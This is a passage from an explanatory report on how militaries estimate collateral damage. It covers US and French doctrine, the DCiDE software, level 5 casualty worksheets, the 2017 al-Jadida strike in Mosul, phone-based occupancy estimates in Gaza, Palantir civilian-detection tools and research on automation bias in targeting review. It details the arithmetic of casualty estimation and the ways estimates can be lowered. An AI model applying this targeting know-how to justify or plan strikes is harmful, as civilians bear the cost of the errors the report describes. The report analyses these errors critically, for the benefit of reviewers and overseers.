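The Joint Chiefs designed the method to work with or without software, and the tools have changed several times. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME), which produces the radius tables, published a revised method in fiscal year 2005, according to DOT&E. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs replaced a 2007 manual with an instruction that also covered no-strike lists. The authorised programs then were the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. The radius may appear in older files under its former name, "effective miss distance".

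The later tool is DCiDE, short for Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation. It now runs within a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine (DIEE). According to DOT&E's fiscal year 2023 report of the same name, users locate the target on an image, estimate what a weapon would do to it, measure its coordinates, estimate collateral damage in DCiDE, and then send the finished graphics to databases.

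DCiDE uses simplified models that run quickly. Engineers build them from slower, more detailed simulations, which they check against live tests. DOT&E wrote in 2023 that engineers must minimize the uncertainty in the detailed predictions because the quick models depend on them. The line that DCiDE draws on the map does not show users this uncertainty.

US Central Command told the trade publication Defense Daily that the method itself is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that DCiDE needs direct input from trained analysts. Under the 2015 instruction, people have to settle at least the following:

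- Which building is the target, and where its outline runs.
- Which weapon the crew will use and how. The CDE analyst normally takes this from a weaponeer, a specialist who matches weapons to targets.
- Which civilian buildings stand nearby without being on the no-strike list.
- What those buildings are made of, what people use them for, and whether anyone could be living in them.

Software can then look up the radius, draw the area and measure the distances faster and with fewer errors than a person with a ruler. But most of the mistakes in the workshop examples above, such as mistaking a house for a shed, happen before the software draws anything.

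Running the whole sequence in one program avoids the errors that analysts can make when copying coordinates between systems, but one wrong outline can then affect every later step. If the analyst traces the building next to the workshop instead of the workshop, the coordinates, weapon estimate and hazard area will all be wrong but consistent with one another, so a reviewer who only compares them will not find the mistake. The reviewer has to check the outline against the intelligence that led to the target, on an image they have opened separately.

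Old records can also enter here. DOT&E reports that in fiscal year 2025 developers extended DIEE's links to other targeting systems, including MARS, the DIA's planned replacement for its ageing target database. If an outdated label carries over into MARS, the analyst may start from it.

### The French version

*Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), describes a method with the same five levels and vocabulary, and calls it totally interoperable with the method of US forces and NATO. France and the United States still differ on points that matter in reviewing a coalition strike.

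The French defence staff set their own threshold for acceptable risk to civilians and can change it from one theatre to another. The doctrine gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples. The distances depend on that threshold, so a French and a US analyst could correctly reach different results for the same house and weapon. Readers of a coalition file need to know whose threshold was used before they can interpret the word "low".

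Under French doctrine, the higher the level, the more senior the person who must approve the strike. In the US instruction, the approving authority depends mainly on the orders for the operation. The French rule ensures that a senior officer hears about the harder cases, but it may also give a hurried staff a reason to finish at a lower level.

The French CICDE says the risk to civilians stays constant from level 1 to level 4, because tighter restrictions make up for the shorter distances. The US Joint Chiefs say the risk rises, from the lowest probability of collateral damage at level 1 to a "slightly elevated" risk for guided weapons at level 4. The two descriptions are compatible if the French one refers to the highest risk allowed at the edge of the area. The US description is more useful to a commander because people are nearer to the explosion at level 4 and their safety depends on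 more restrictions working as planned.

French planners also have to consider indirect harm, such as from a strike on a power station that supplies a hospital. Neither country's distance test covers this. A hospital 5 kilometres from the power station lies far outside any hazard area, but the strike would still put its patients on ventilators at risk.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list secondary explosions, such as ammunition or fuel blowing up when the weapon hits, among the things the method does not account for. If the workshop does hold rockets, they may explode, and the area in danger could be much larger than the one on the map. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable as evidence that the workshop stores weapons gets stronger, and a commander should hear this along with the result.

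The method also leaves out passers-by unless someone can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. French doctrine makes the same exception for non-combatants who appear suddenly. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to allow for predictable crowds, such as rush-hour traffic or a football match, but analysts can do this only where someone has studied the pattern of life, so the method in effect treats a street that nobody has watched as empty.

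The estimate does not account for malfunctions or changes of tactics. If a pilot changes the approach to avoid ground fire, the estimate no longer describes the strike. An investigator can check whether the strike matched the estimate by comparing the restrictions in the CDE result with the flight and weapon records.

The tables apply to soft soil and rolling terrain. The Joint Chiefs say the true radius can be significantly larger on flat open ground, and that hard soil, desert and jungle can also change the effects. They tell commanders to consider such conditions but give no correction factor. If the workshop stood on a flat, hard plain, the house at 55 metres might be at more risk than the table indicates.

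The Joint Chiefs do not require a CDE for weapons such as machine guns, tank cannon and most aircraft guns, because the danger from these comes mainly from where the rounds land. A missing estimate therefore does not prove that anyone broke a rule, and the investigator first has to find out which weapon the crew used. The legal duties to civilians apply whether or not a CDE is required.

The Joint Chiefs call the result a conservative characterisation of the risk. Several features support this, including rounding up and using the least accurate guidance system to set a guided weapon's radius. But the omissions all make the estimate less conservative, and the harm from one exploding rocket store could exceed the margin these features add. The instruction warns analysts and commanders not to treat its values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral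 Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that studies in 2010 and 2018 called for validating the estimates with real-world data.

### Estimates made in the field

The Joint Chiefs want crews and controllers to use the same concepts and tables for spoken field estimates in dynamic targeting, but they normally do not authorise level 4. This makes sense, since level 4 depends on judging construction and on detailed restrictions, but it means a crew can't use the refined analysis to lower a high estimate. With the invented radii, a truck parked at the workshop has three houses inside its level 3 area, so a field estimate would have to stay high until the truck moved.

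Once the truck moves, the estimate depends on where it will be when the weapon detonates. The Joint Chiefs suggest drawing the radius around the civilian buildings along the route and counting any stretch of road inside those circles as high. Suppose two farmhouses stand 400 metres apart beside a straight road, and the radius is 140 metres. The stretch outside both circles is 120 metres long, and a truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour crosses it in 12 seconds. If 30 seconds pass between the clearance to fire and the detonation, the controller has to give clearance when the truck is 300 metres short of the point of impact. If the driver then brakes for a pothole, the truck may still be beside the first farmhouse when the weapon detonates.

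The tables add to the difficulty because they use the delivery error for a fixed target. The Joint Chiefs accept this because they assume the weapon can follow the target's movements, and they ask analysts to be suitably conservative. *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem*, an opinion article from the U.S. Field Artillery Association, lists among the method's limitations that it was designed for stationary targets that satellite images can reliably identify.

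A record of a field estimate should therefore include the times of the clearance and the detonation, and the truck's position at each. A reviewer can then redo the estimate on a map, which would be impossible with only the note "CDE low".

The Joint Chiefs write that nobody should use the collateral damage estimation method as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and that the method does not limit the right of self-defence. A rough estimate may be all that anyone can manage when troops are under fire. It is harder to justify when a crew has been watching a truck for an hour and could have asked an operations centre for a formal estimate.

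### Misidentified targets and automation

The Joint Chiefs said in 2015 that most collateral damage came from misidentified targets. If that is still true, a program that never made an error in levels 1 to 4 would prevent fewer than half of all collateral damage incidents.

The remark may overstate the share of incidents that begin with a misidentified target, because it rests on uneven feedback from operations. Somebody usually finds out when a strike hits the wrong building, but the death of a neighbour beside the right building may go unrecorded, especially if the estimate was low and nobody went to look.

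Faster estimates could increase the harm. Suppose a unit misidentifies the target in 10 of every 1,000 strikes, and a shortage of CDE analysts limits how many strikes it can carry out. If software lets the unit carry out 2,000 strikes in the time it used to need for 1,000, it will hit 20 wrong targets instead of 10, even though every hazard area is as accurate as before. The commander decides whether to use the time saved for more strikes or for identifying targets.

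Automation can also remove an unintended check on the target. An analyst who searches a recent image for unlisted civilian buildings also looks at the target, perhaps more closely than anyone has for years. If software instead fills in the civilian objects from a database and draws the area automatically, the analyst may never need to study the image. No public source describes the CDE for the strike in Minab, but an analyst who searched a current image of that naval compound for civilian objects would have had a good chance of noticing a separate entrance and a play area.

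Looking up the radius and measuring distances are therefore the safest parts to automate. Searching for civilian buildings is harder to automate safely. If 40 buildings stand in the hazard area, a detector that finds 90 percent of buildings would miss about four, and one of them could be the house 30 metres from the workshop wall. The same detector could help a lot if it ran after the analyst's own search, because it would sometimes find a house that the analyst had mistaken for a shed.

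## Estimating how many civilians would be killed or injured

The house 30 metres from the workshop is still inside the hazard area after level 4, so the analyst goes on to level 5 and estimates how many people a strike would kill or injure there. Under the 2015 instruction of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the estimate takes one short multiplication per building.

### The level 5 worksheet

The analyst lists the civilian buildings and outdoor places inside the hazard area, leaving out any that a wall or another building shields. Each place gets a line on a standard worksheet, with four entries:

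- the *total floor area* in square feet (length times width times number of floors)
- the *fraction affected*, the share of the place that lies inside the hazard area, in steps of 5 percent
- the *population density* in people per 1,000 square feet, for that type of place at that time
- the *casualty factor*, which is either 1.0 or 0.25

The instruction gives this formula:

casualty estimate = (affected square footage / 1000) × (population density) × (casualty factor)

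The affected square footage is the floor area times the fraction affected. The analyst does the calculation separately for day, night and special events, adds up the lines, and rounds each total up to a whole number.

Suppose the house by the workshop has one floor measuring 40 by 25 feet and lies wholly inside the area, and the table gives 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night (all figures are invented). The night estimate is 1 × 8 × 0.25 = 2 casualties.

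A building's casualty factor is 1.0 if any part of it lies within the inner half of the radius, meaning everyone in the affected part counts as a casualty, and 0.25 if it touches only the outer half. The invented level 4 radius was 50 metres, so the inner half ends at 25 metres and the house gets 0.25. If the house stood six metres closer, at 24 metres from the wall, the factor would be 1.0 and the estimate would be 8, four times as high. A reviewer should therefore check closely any building near the halfway line.

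The factor is always 1.0 for people in an outdoor place such as a market, and for the target itself if it has a civilian use. For example, if a carpenter rents the front room of a targeted workshop, the workshop goes on the first line of the sheet.

The analyst then adds any human shields the staff have not found a way to protect. The Joint Chiefs count people the enemy has forced or tricked into being there and people whose status is unknown, but not voluntary shields, whom they regard as taking part in the fighting. Moving ten people from "unknown" to "voluntary" therefore lowers the estimate by ten, so a reviewer should ask who reclassified them and on what evidence.

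The worksheet combines deaths and injuries in a single total, so an estimate of 8 could mean eight dead or eight wounded. The Joint Chiefs warn against portraying the estimate as a precise "casualty count".

### Where the densities come from

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the population density tables with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Each regional command is responsible for the tables for its region and tells the laboratory which areas it needs first. A command can use several tables for one country if some parts are more densely populated than others.

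The blank table in the instruction has rows for more than two dozen types of place. For example, a middle-class house in a town and a house in a slum have separate rows, as do a school and a hospital. The columns are for day, night and special events, such as religious holidays. Unless the staff have better information, "day" runs from the start of morning twilight to the end of evening twilight, so an estimate for a summer evening may still treat a family as at work when everyone is home for dinner.

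Whether a strike goes ahead can depend on the time of day. If the estimated casualties exceed the cut-off value only at night, staff can record a "low" estimate with the restriction "Day attack only". This restriction protects people only if they leave the building during the day.

The Joint Chiefs describe the values as standard maximum densities for each activity, so in peacetime the table may overstate how many people are in an ordinary house. But the table describes what people normally do in a building, and war changes that. The blank table has no row for a school where displaced families sleep. If an analyst uses the ordinary row for schools, the night density is presumably close to zero, and the casualty estimate will be too, even for a large school.

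Staff can replace the table value with better information, such as pattern-of-life data or the assessment of a commander on the ground. They must record any use of pattern-of-life data on the estimate and in the target database, so an overseer can tell whether a number came from a table or from observation. The refined figure is valid only while staff keep it up to date. A figure that differs from the table without such a record needs an explanation.

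### Twenty people or eighty

In another invented case, one end of a two-storey block of flats stands close to a target, and half the block lies inside the hazard area. The block is 100 feet long and 20 feet wide, so it has 4,000 square feet of floor, of which 2,000 are affected. The table gives 5 people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is 1.0 because the near end lies within the inner half of the radius. The estimate is 2 thousand square feet × 5 × 1.0 = 10 casualties, half of the 20 people expected in the whole block.

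If families from a bombed district have moved in with relatives and the block now holds 80 people, the same calculation gives 40. The table below shows how the estimate changes if one input differs from what the analyst entered.

| What is different | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The block is 110 feet long | 11 |
| 55 percent of it is inside the area | 11 |
| It has three floors | 15 |
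| It touches only the outer half of the radius, so the casualty factor is 0.25 | 3 |
| It holds 80 people | 40 |

Occupancy accounts for most of the error in the estimate. Measuring errors have little effect. An error in the casualty factor does matter, but a reviewer with the radius and a map can correct it in a minute. The map doesn't show that 80 people live in the block, and the number could be higher.

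The calculation is also based on the assumption that people are spread evenly over the floor area. The number in danger could be anywhere from zero, if all 80 people sleep at the far end of the block, to 80, if they all sleep in the half nearest the target. Families who fear an attack may well crowd into one part of a building, such as the lowest floor.

Staff probably tend to underestimate the number of civilians in a city at war. An army captain writes in an article for the U.S. Field Artillery Association that staff can significantly underestimate civilian numbers in urban areas, but offers no data. Displacement also makes the errors uneven because people who leave one building fill another, so staff can have the right total for a district and still be badly wrong about each house in it.

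### The house in al-Jadida

The obvious remedy is to watch the building. If a drone crew sees nine people go in on two evenings and come out in the mornings, the staff know much more than they could learn from a table. But observation misses people who stay indoors, and people under bombardment have good reason to do so.

On 17 March 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi soldiers from the second storey of a house in the al-Jadida district. A US-led coalition aircraft hit the house with a single guided bomb. Isler (2017), the US Air Force general who investigated the strike, concluded in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that it killed 101 civilians sheltering on the floors below and four people next door. Witnesses and media reports placed another 36 people at the house, but investigators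 could not establish what had happened to them.

The Iraqi soldiers had held the same line for three days and had watched the area continuously, including the house. Neither they nor the coalition's surveillance detected the families going in. Islamic State fighters had driven people out of their homes, and a well-known neighbour had invited the displaced people to take refuge with him. The fighters had also knocked holes through walls to move between buildings unseen. Isler does not say how the families got in.

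An observer should ask what the sensor would have shown if the house had been full. In al-Jadida, it would have shown the same thing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a house near the front line is equally likely to be empty or to shelter 100 people. The chance that observers see nobody in three days is 95 percent if the house is empty and 40 percent if it is full. After three days without a sighting, the chance that the house is full is still about 30 percent (0.5 × 0.4 divided by the sum of 0.5 × 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.95). The expected number of people inside is therefore about 30, while a record of "no civilians observed" suggests none.

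The second cause of the deaths was that the bomb set off explosives Islamic State had stored in the back of the house. Isler reports that the store contained more than four times as much explosive as the bomb, and that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the building. Investigators found traces of explosives that the bomb did not contain, and a crater some way from where the bomb had hit.

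The worksheet shows roughly how much each cause contributed. With 101 people inside, a fifth of the house affected and a casualty factor of 1.0, the estimate would have been about 20 casualties. With nobody known to be inside, it would have been zero. The other 80 or so deaths came from the stored explosives. The method leaves out secondary explosions, so no level 5 estimate could have included most of the deaths. But even without knowing about the explosives, a commander who knew that 101 people were in the house would have faced a very different decision about two snipers.

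Isler concluded that the commander who approved the strike could not have predicted that civilians were there. It seems fair to say that the commander could not have predicted the explosives. Whether he could have predicted the civilians is more debatable, because surveillance had shown fighters evicting families, who had to have gone somewhere. The evictions didn't show which house the families were in, but they were a reason to doubt that any intact building nearby was empty. The strike was the sixth of 81 that the coalition carried out that day in support of the Iraqi advance, so there was little time to consider this.

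The number of dead is also disputed. A case file in the Airwars archive (2022) lists allegations of 230 to 520 killed. According to the file, the Iraqi military counted 61 dead and blamed Islamic State, while civil defence workers at the scene reported at least 137 bodies.

### Phone activity in Gaza

No army has enough drones and analysts to watch every house in a city. In October 2023, Israeli officers showed journalists a system for estimating how many civilians remained in each part of Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch's (2024) summary of the press reports, a screen at the army's southern headquarters showed Gaza in 620 sections, coloured by how many residents had left. The system tracked more than a million mobile phones, mostly by working out which cell towers each could reach. Officers said the results informed which actions the military could take in a section and which weapons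 it could use.

Gaza had 1,041,198 active phone subscriptions before the war, so a section held nearly 1,700 phones on average. That is enough to judge fairly well whether a neighbourhood is emptying, but it gives no information about a particular house.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the military had also used phone data for individual strikes. According to the Australian news agency AAP, the newspaper found that the military "often relied on a crude statistical model" of civilian risk, based mainly on phone use. Israel Hayom (2024), describing the same report, notes that earlier campaigns had relied on detailed surveillance.

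+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (2025) gives the most detailed description of the calculation, citing two Israeli intelligence sources. They said the army marked a neighbourhood "green" when it estimated that no more than 20 percent of the population remained. The software then applied the neighbourhood's departure rate to every house, so if an estimated 80 percent had left, it counted two people in a house where ten had lived before the war. One source said the entire area they were dealing with in Khan Younis, in southern Gaza, was marked green when it clearly had not emptied.

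If phone activity in a district falls to 25 percent of its earlier level, a building that had 40 residents gets an estimate of 10, even if all 40 are still there.

The first is that phones go silent while their owners stay, and the software then counts those people as having left. Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, the territory's only power station ran out of fuel, and the bombing wrecked much of the phone network. Human Rights Watch argues that this made the already imprecise location data less reliable.

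An overseer with access to the data could test for this by adding up the phones in all sections. If 100,000 phones disappear from the north and only 40,000 more appear in the south, the other 60,000 have probably gone silent, and many of their owners may still be at home.

The second kind of error can occur even if every phone is charged. Suppose eight buildings each had 40 residents, and six empty out while two stay full. Then 80 of the 320 people remain, or 25 percent. The software shows 10 people in each building, which gives the correct total but is wrong for all eight. The strikes are also unlikely to be spread evenly over the buildings. If the army wants to hit a man at home, it will pick a building where somebody still lives, and there the true number is 40, four times the software's estimate.

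The population figure an estimate starts from can also be wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently posted by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included the number of attacks, people's movements, and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not confirm what the military used the data for.

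There is little evidence about how large the errors are. +972 Magazine reports that at one school the army bombed in 2025, three times as many civilians died as the army had estimated were there, so the estimate was too low by a factor of at least three. The magazine also describes a strike on a home in Khan Younis that killed nine of a doctor's ten children and fatally wounded her husband. The army said it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The software's estimate for that house is not known. Fortune (2024) relates that an earlier +972 article quoted sources who said some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building.

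The Israeli military rejects the criticism in general terms. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, it told The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods, and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. In a statement to The Washington Post about its data tools, carried by the NZ Herald, it said that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage". Neither quoted statement explains how a neighbourhood's phone activity could show who is in a single house. +972 Magazine published its article before receiving a reply, and the military had not answered the questions Human Rights Watch sent it in May 2024.

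Several of the sources who spoke to +972 Magazine said the civilian deaths followed directly from lenient policies on civilian harm, not only from bad estimates. They said the low estimates made it possible to approve more strikes and call them proportionate. If they are right, better occupancy data would have changed the recorded casualty estimates more than the number of strikes. The two intelligence sources who described how the software estimated occupancy are anonymous, but their account matches separate reporting by The New York Times.

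### Software that flags civilians

Developers now offer tools meant to detect civilians whom staff overlook. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two such tools that Palantir engineers demonstrated at an exhibition in Washington.

The Collateral Concern Check makes a user search around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. It always searches the no-strike list. The commander's staff choose the other data sets, the search distance and how many times to repeat the check before a strike. This older kind of calculator is useful because a hurried user can't skip the search. But it finds only places that are in the data and within the search distance, so it can miss a shelter if the staff choose a short distance or leave out an aid agency's list of shelters.

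The second tool, part of Palantir's Target Workbench, uses AI to look for signs of civilians in less structured material, including photographs, videos, social media posts and reports from aid workers. A Palantir engineer said that it could track people passing through an area, who are otherwise hard for users to account for. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and confirmed ones go into the next check. If the tool works, it would partly fill the CDE method's gap in accounting for passers-by.

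The density table doesn't include information such as an aid worker's report that 80 people are sleeping in a school. If someone has written such a report, software can find it among thousands of documents faster than a person can. This could easily be the most valuable thing these tools do for the estimate.

Detecting people in overhead images is more limited, because roofs hide the people under them. Suppose 8 of the 80 people in the block of flats are outside when the drone passes, and a detector that finds 90 percent of visible people marks 7 of them. If an analyst takes 7 as the number of residents and replaces the table's 20 with it, the casualty estimate drops from 10 to 4, when it should be 40. A detector with perfect recall would have marked 8 and led to the same estimate. A lack of detections is therefore a poor reason to lower an estimate, although detecting people outside a building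 is a good reason to raise it.

Palantir's tools could add phone locations, among other sources, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This could introduce the same error as in the Gaza method, but the error would be harder to notice because the user would see a single "civilian presence" result drawn from several sources. A reviewer should ask whether any source has reduced the estimated number of people and, if so, whether that source covers the building or only the neighbourhood.

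Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit, told the magazine that AI might help armed forces improve their record, but she sees a tension between its speed and the need to study carefully who lives in a place. David Deptula, a retired US general, calls such tools very useful but doubts that staff would use them in a war with China, where there would be thousands of targets a day.

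Palantir gave a vendor's demonstration, and the magazine cites no independent test of either tool. A useful test for level 5 would use buildings where the testers already know how many people are inside, including some where nobody comes out, and compare the tool's figure with the true one for each building. An average over a district would hide errors in individual buildings, as it does with the phones.

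## Reviewing the software's output, and why reviewers rely on it too much

Palantir's tool for spotting signs of civilians requires its user to confirm or reject each detection, and most software in the targeting cycle has a similar step. This review is the main safeguard in decision support, but it protects people only if reviewers can pick out the wrong results among many that look alike.

### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

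*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves the workshop because the platform labels it a weapons store. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert appeared, as when an analyst does not search the hazard area for houses because the detector marked none.

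*Complacency* is the loss of attention that follows when a system has worked well for a long time. The reviewer still opens every file but examines each less carefully, so reliable software can make review worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

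*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure, in which people trust their own judgement over a program's output even though the evidence favours the program. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim, that the system's recorded data showed the plane climbing while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending.

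A reviewer can rely on software too much in some conditions and too little in others, for example by trusting a detector in fog, where it often fails, and overruling it on clear days, when it is more reliable. Accepting 98 results out of 100 is not a sign of bias if 98 are correct, so nobody can tell whether reviewers rely too much on a program without knowing how often it is wrong.

### Fourteen minutes per target

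Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 reviewers work for 12 hours on 1,000 proposed targets. If nobody takes a break, each target gets about 14 minutes of one reviewer's time, far more than the 20 seconds per name that Israeli officers reported in Gaza. But in those 14 minutes the reviewer has to read the file, compare the newest image with the one behind the original label, check the outline and find out who uses the building now. Each reviewer also has to do this for 50 targets in a row.

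If 10 percent of the 1,000 targets on a list are wrong, the list contains 100 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of them let 20 through, and reviewers who catch 20 percent let 80 through. The table adds three cases with better software. It leaves out correct targets that reviewers reject by mistake.

| Wrong targets among 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Targets rejected | Wrong targets approved |
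|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |

Suppose software proposes 100 wrong targets and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. If better software proposed only 50 wrong targets and reviewers still caught 80 percent, 10 would get through. But if reviewers noticed the improvement and relaxed until they caught only half, 25 would get through. The better software reduces the number that get through only if reviewers catch more than 60 percent.

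The table also shows why a rejection rate means little by itself. Reviewers reject 20 targets in both the second and last rows, but 80 wrong targets get through in the second and 5 in the last. To tell these cases apart, an overseer needs an independent estimate of how many targets were wrong to begin with.

Reviewers can spend less time on easy targets and more on hard ones. If they spend 4 minutes on each of the 500 easiest files, they have almost 25 minutes for each of the others. This is sensible if they pick the easy files well. But if they pick them using the software's confidence scores, they risk missing the mistakes with the highest scores, and high-confidence mistakes were common in the US Air Force test.

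### Advice that comes after the evidence has gone

A reviewer may lack time, and may also be unable to look at the evidence again. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied people in the second situation. The participants, 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 Americans online, took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, but the participants did not know this.

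When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for first answers to 53.8 percent for the answers people gave after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike, and most participants said they took the task seriously. The robot had also told them it could be wrong.

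The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants reversed their answers in 67.9 percent of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed and in 65.1 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. An analyst who sees only a label on a screen should therefore expect to be influenced about as much.

The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The researchers had made the task hard enough to leave them unsure, and their average confidence in their first answer was about 55 out of 100. They got no feedback on who had been right in earlier rounds. On average, the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an uncertain answer is reasonable for someone who believes that, but they were wrong to believe it without evidence. The change also brought little certainty, since laboratory participants who reversed their answers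 were about 48 percent confident both before and after.

Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may be ordinary willingness to take advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Robots in the moral loop*. They had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. The cadets then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the study cannot show that anyone relied on the adviser too much, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference between robot and human advisers. The result suggests that a familiar robot adviser can have about as much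 influence as a human one.

Reviewers in a targeting cell who see a brief or a merged icon without the images behind it are in a similar position to Holbrook's participants. Access to the images can matter more than understanding the program. Most large machine-learning models are *opaque*, meaning that their users cannot see how an input leads to an output. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which such a system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human watches the video, sees no weapon, and stops the error without learning, or needing to know, why the system failed.

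### What people know about AI

Some people are more easily swayed by a recommendation than others. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In the survey experiment, participants identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

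With other factors held constant, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent probability of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer trust its advice more.

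However, the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the AI, not how often the AI misled them. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options. It makes sense for people who can't do the task to take advice, but a trained imagery analyst has much more reason to keep a first answer.

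In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked at errors, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

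These percentages look small partly because the total includes trials in which the advice was correct. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. An overseer needs a rate based only on wrong advice to know how often reviewers accept the software's mistakes.

The cadets and the public hardly differed in algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection of correct advice in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, and concluded that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But the public sample's 1,592 trials are almost exactly what 702 people would produce in five easy rounds if 45 percent of the rounds had AI advice, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, people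 who kept a correct answer because the AI confirmed it were counted as rejecting its advice, and the true rate of aversion is much lower.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have done better because of their training, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public. Their advantage remains after the model adjusts for this difference. The model can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common, or for the more than half of contacted cadets who did not complete the survey.

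Attitudes to AI also seem to matter, but beliefs about its accuracy may matter more than a general liking for it. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports an experiment with real and synthetic faces, in which people with a positive view of AI appeared easier to mislead. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but followed its mistakes less often. Unlike the public, the cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than people.

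The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 percent). In this experiment the description had no connection with how often the advice was correct, although paying attention to testing is a good habit. Analysts in a targeting cell may likewise check a detector less if they hear that it is accredited, even on terrain that the accreditation tests did not cover.

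### Letting the software choose

Designers can influence how much reviewers depend on a program by choosing which steps it performs. Engineers often describe how much of the work a program does with a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before acting. At level 10 it acts without people. Requiring a human to approve every strike corresponds to level 5, where the computer has already narrowed the choice to one option.

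The Tomahawk cruise missile was an early test of these choices. The US Navy was developing a version that controllers could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain mapped each step of the decision to redirect a missile and asked what a controller would no longer know if a computer did that step. They recommended automating the search for missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, because it involves only fixed rules. Choosing the best of these missiles is different, because the controller may have information the computer lacks, such as an intelligence forecast that another target will soon appear.

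They then tested whether a recommendation helps with that choice. Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia took part after about an hour and a half of training and a quiz they had to pass. They worked with two printed versions of a decision aid. One showed only the data on each missile, and the other also marked suggested solutions with icons. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation does not necessarily improve a controller's performance and that the recommendations could cause automation bias. The design that followed kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum.

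When an analyst prepares a target file, a program that lists every building near the target saves a search and hides little information. If the program instead returns "suitable for strike", it still saves work, but the analyst misses what they would have learned by making the assessment.

### When everyone expects someone else to check

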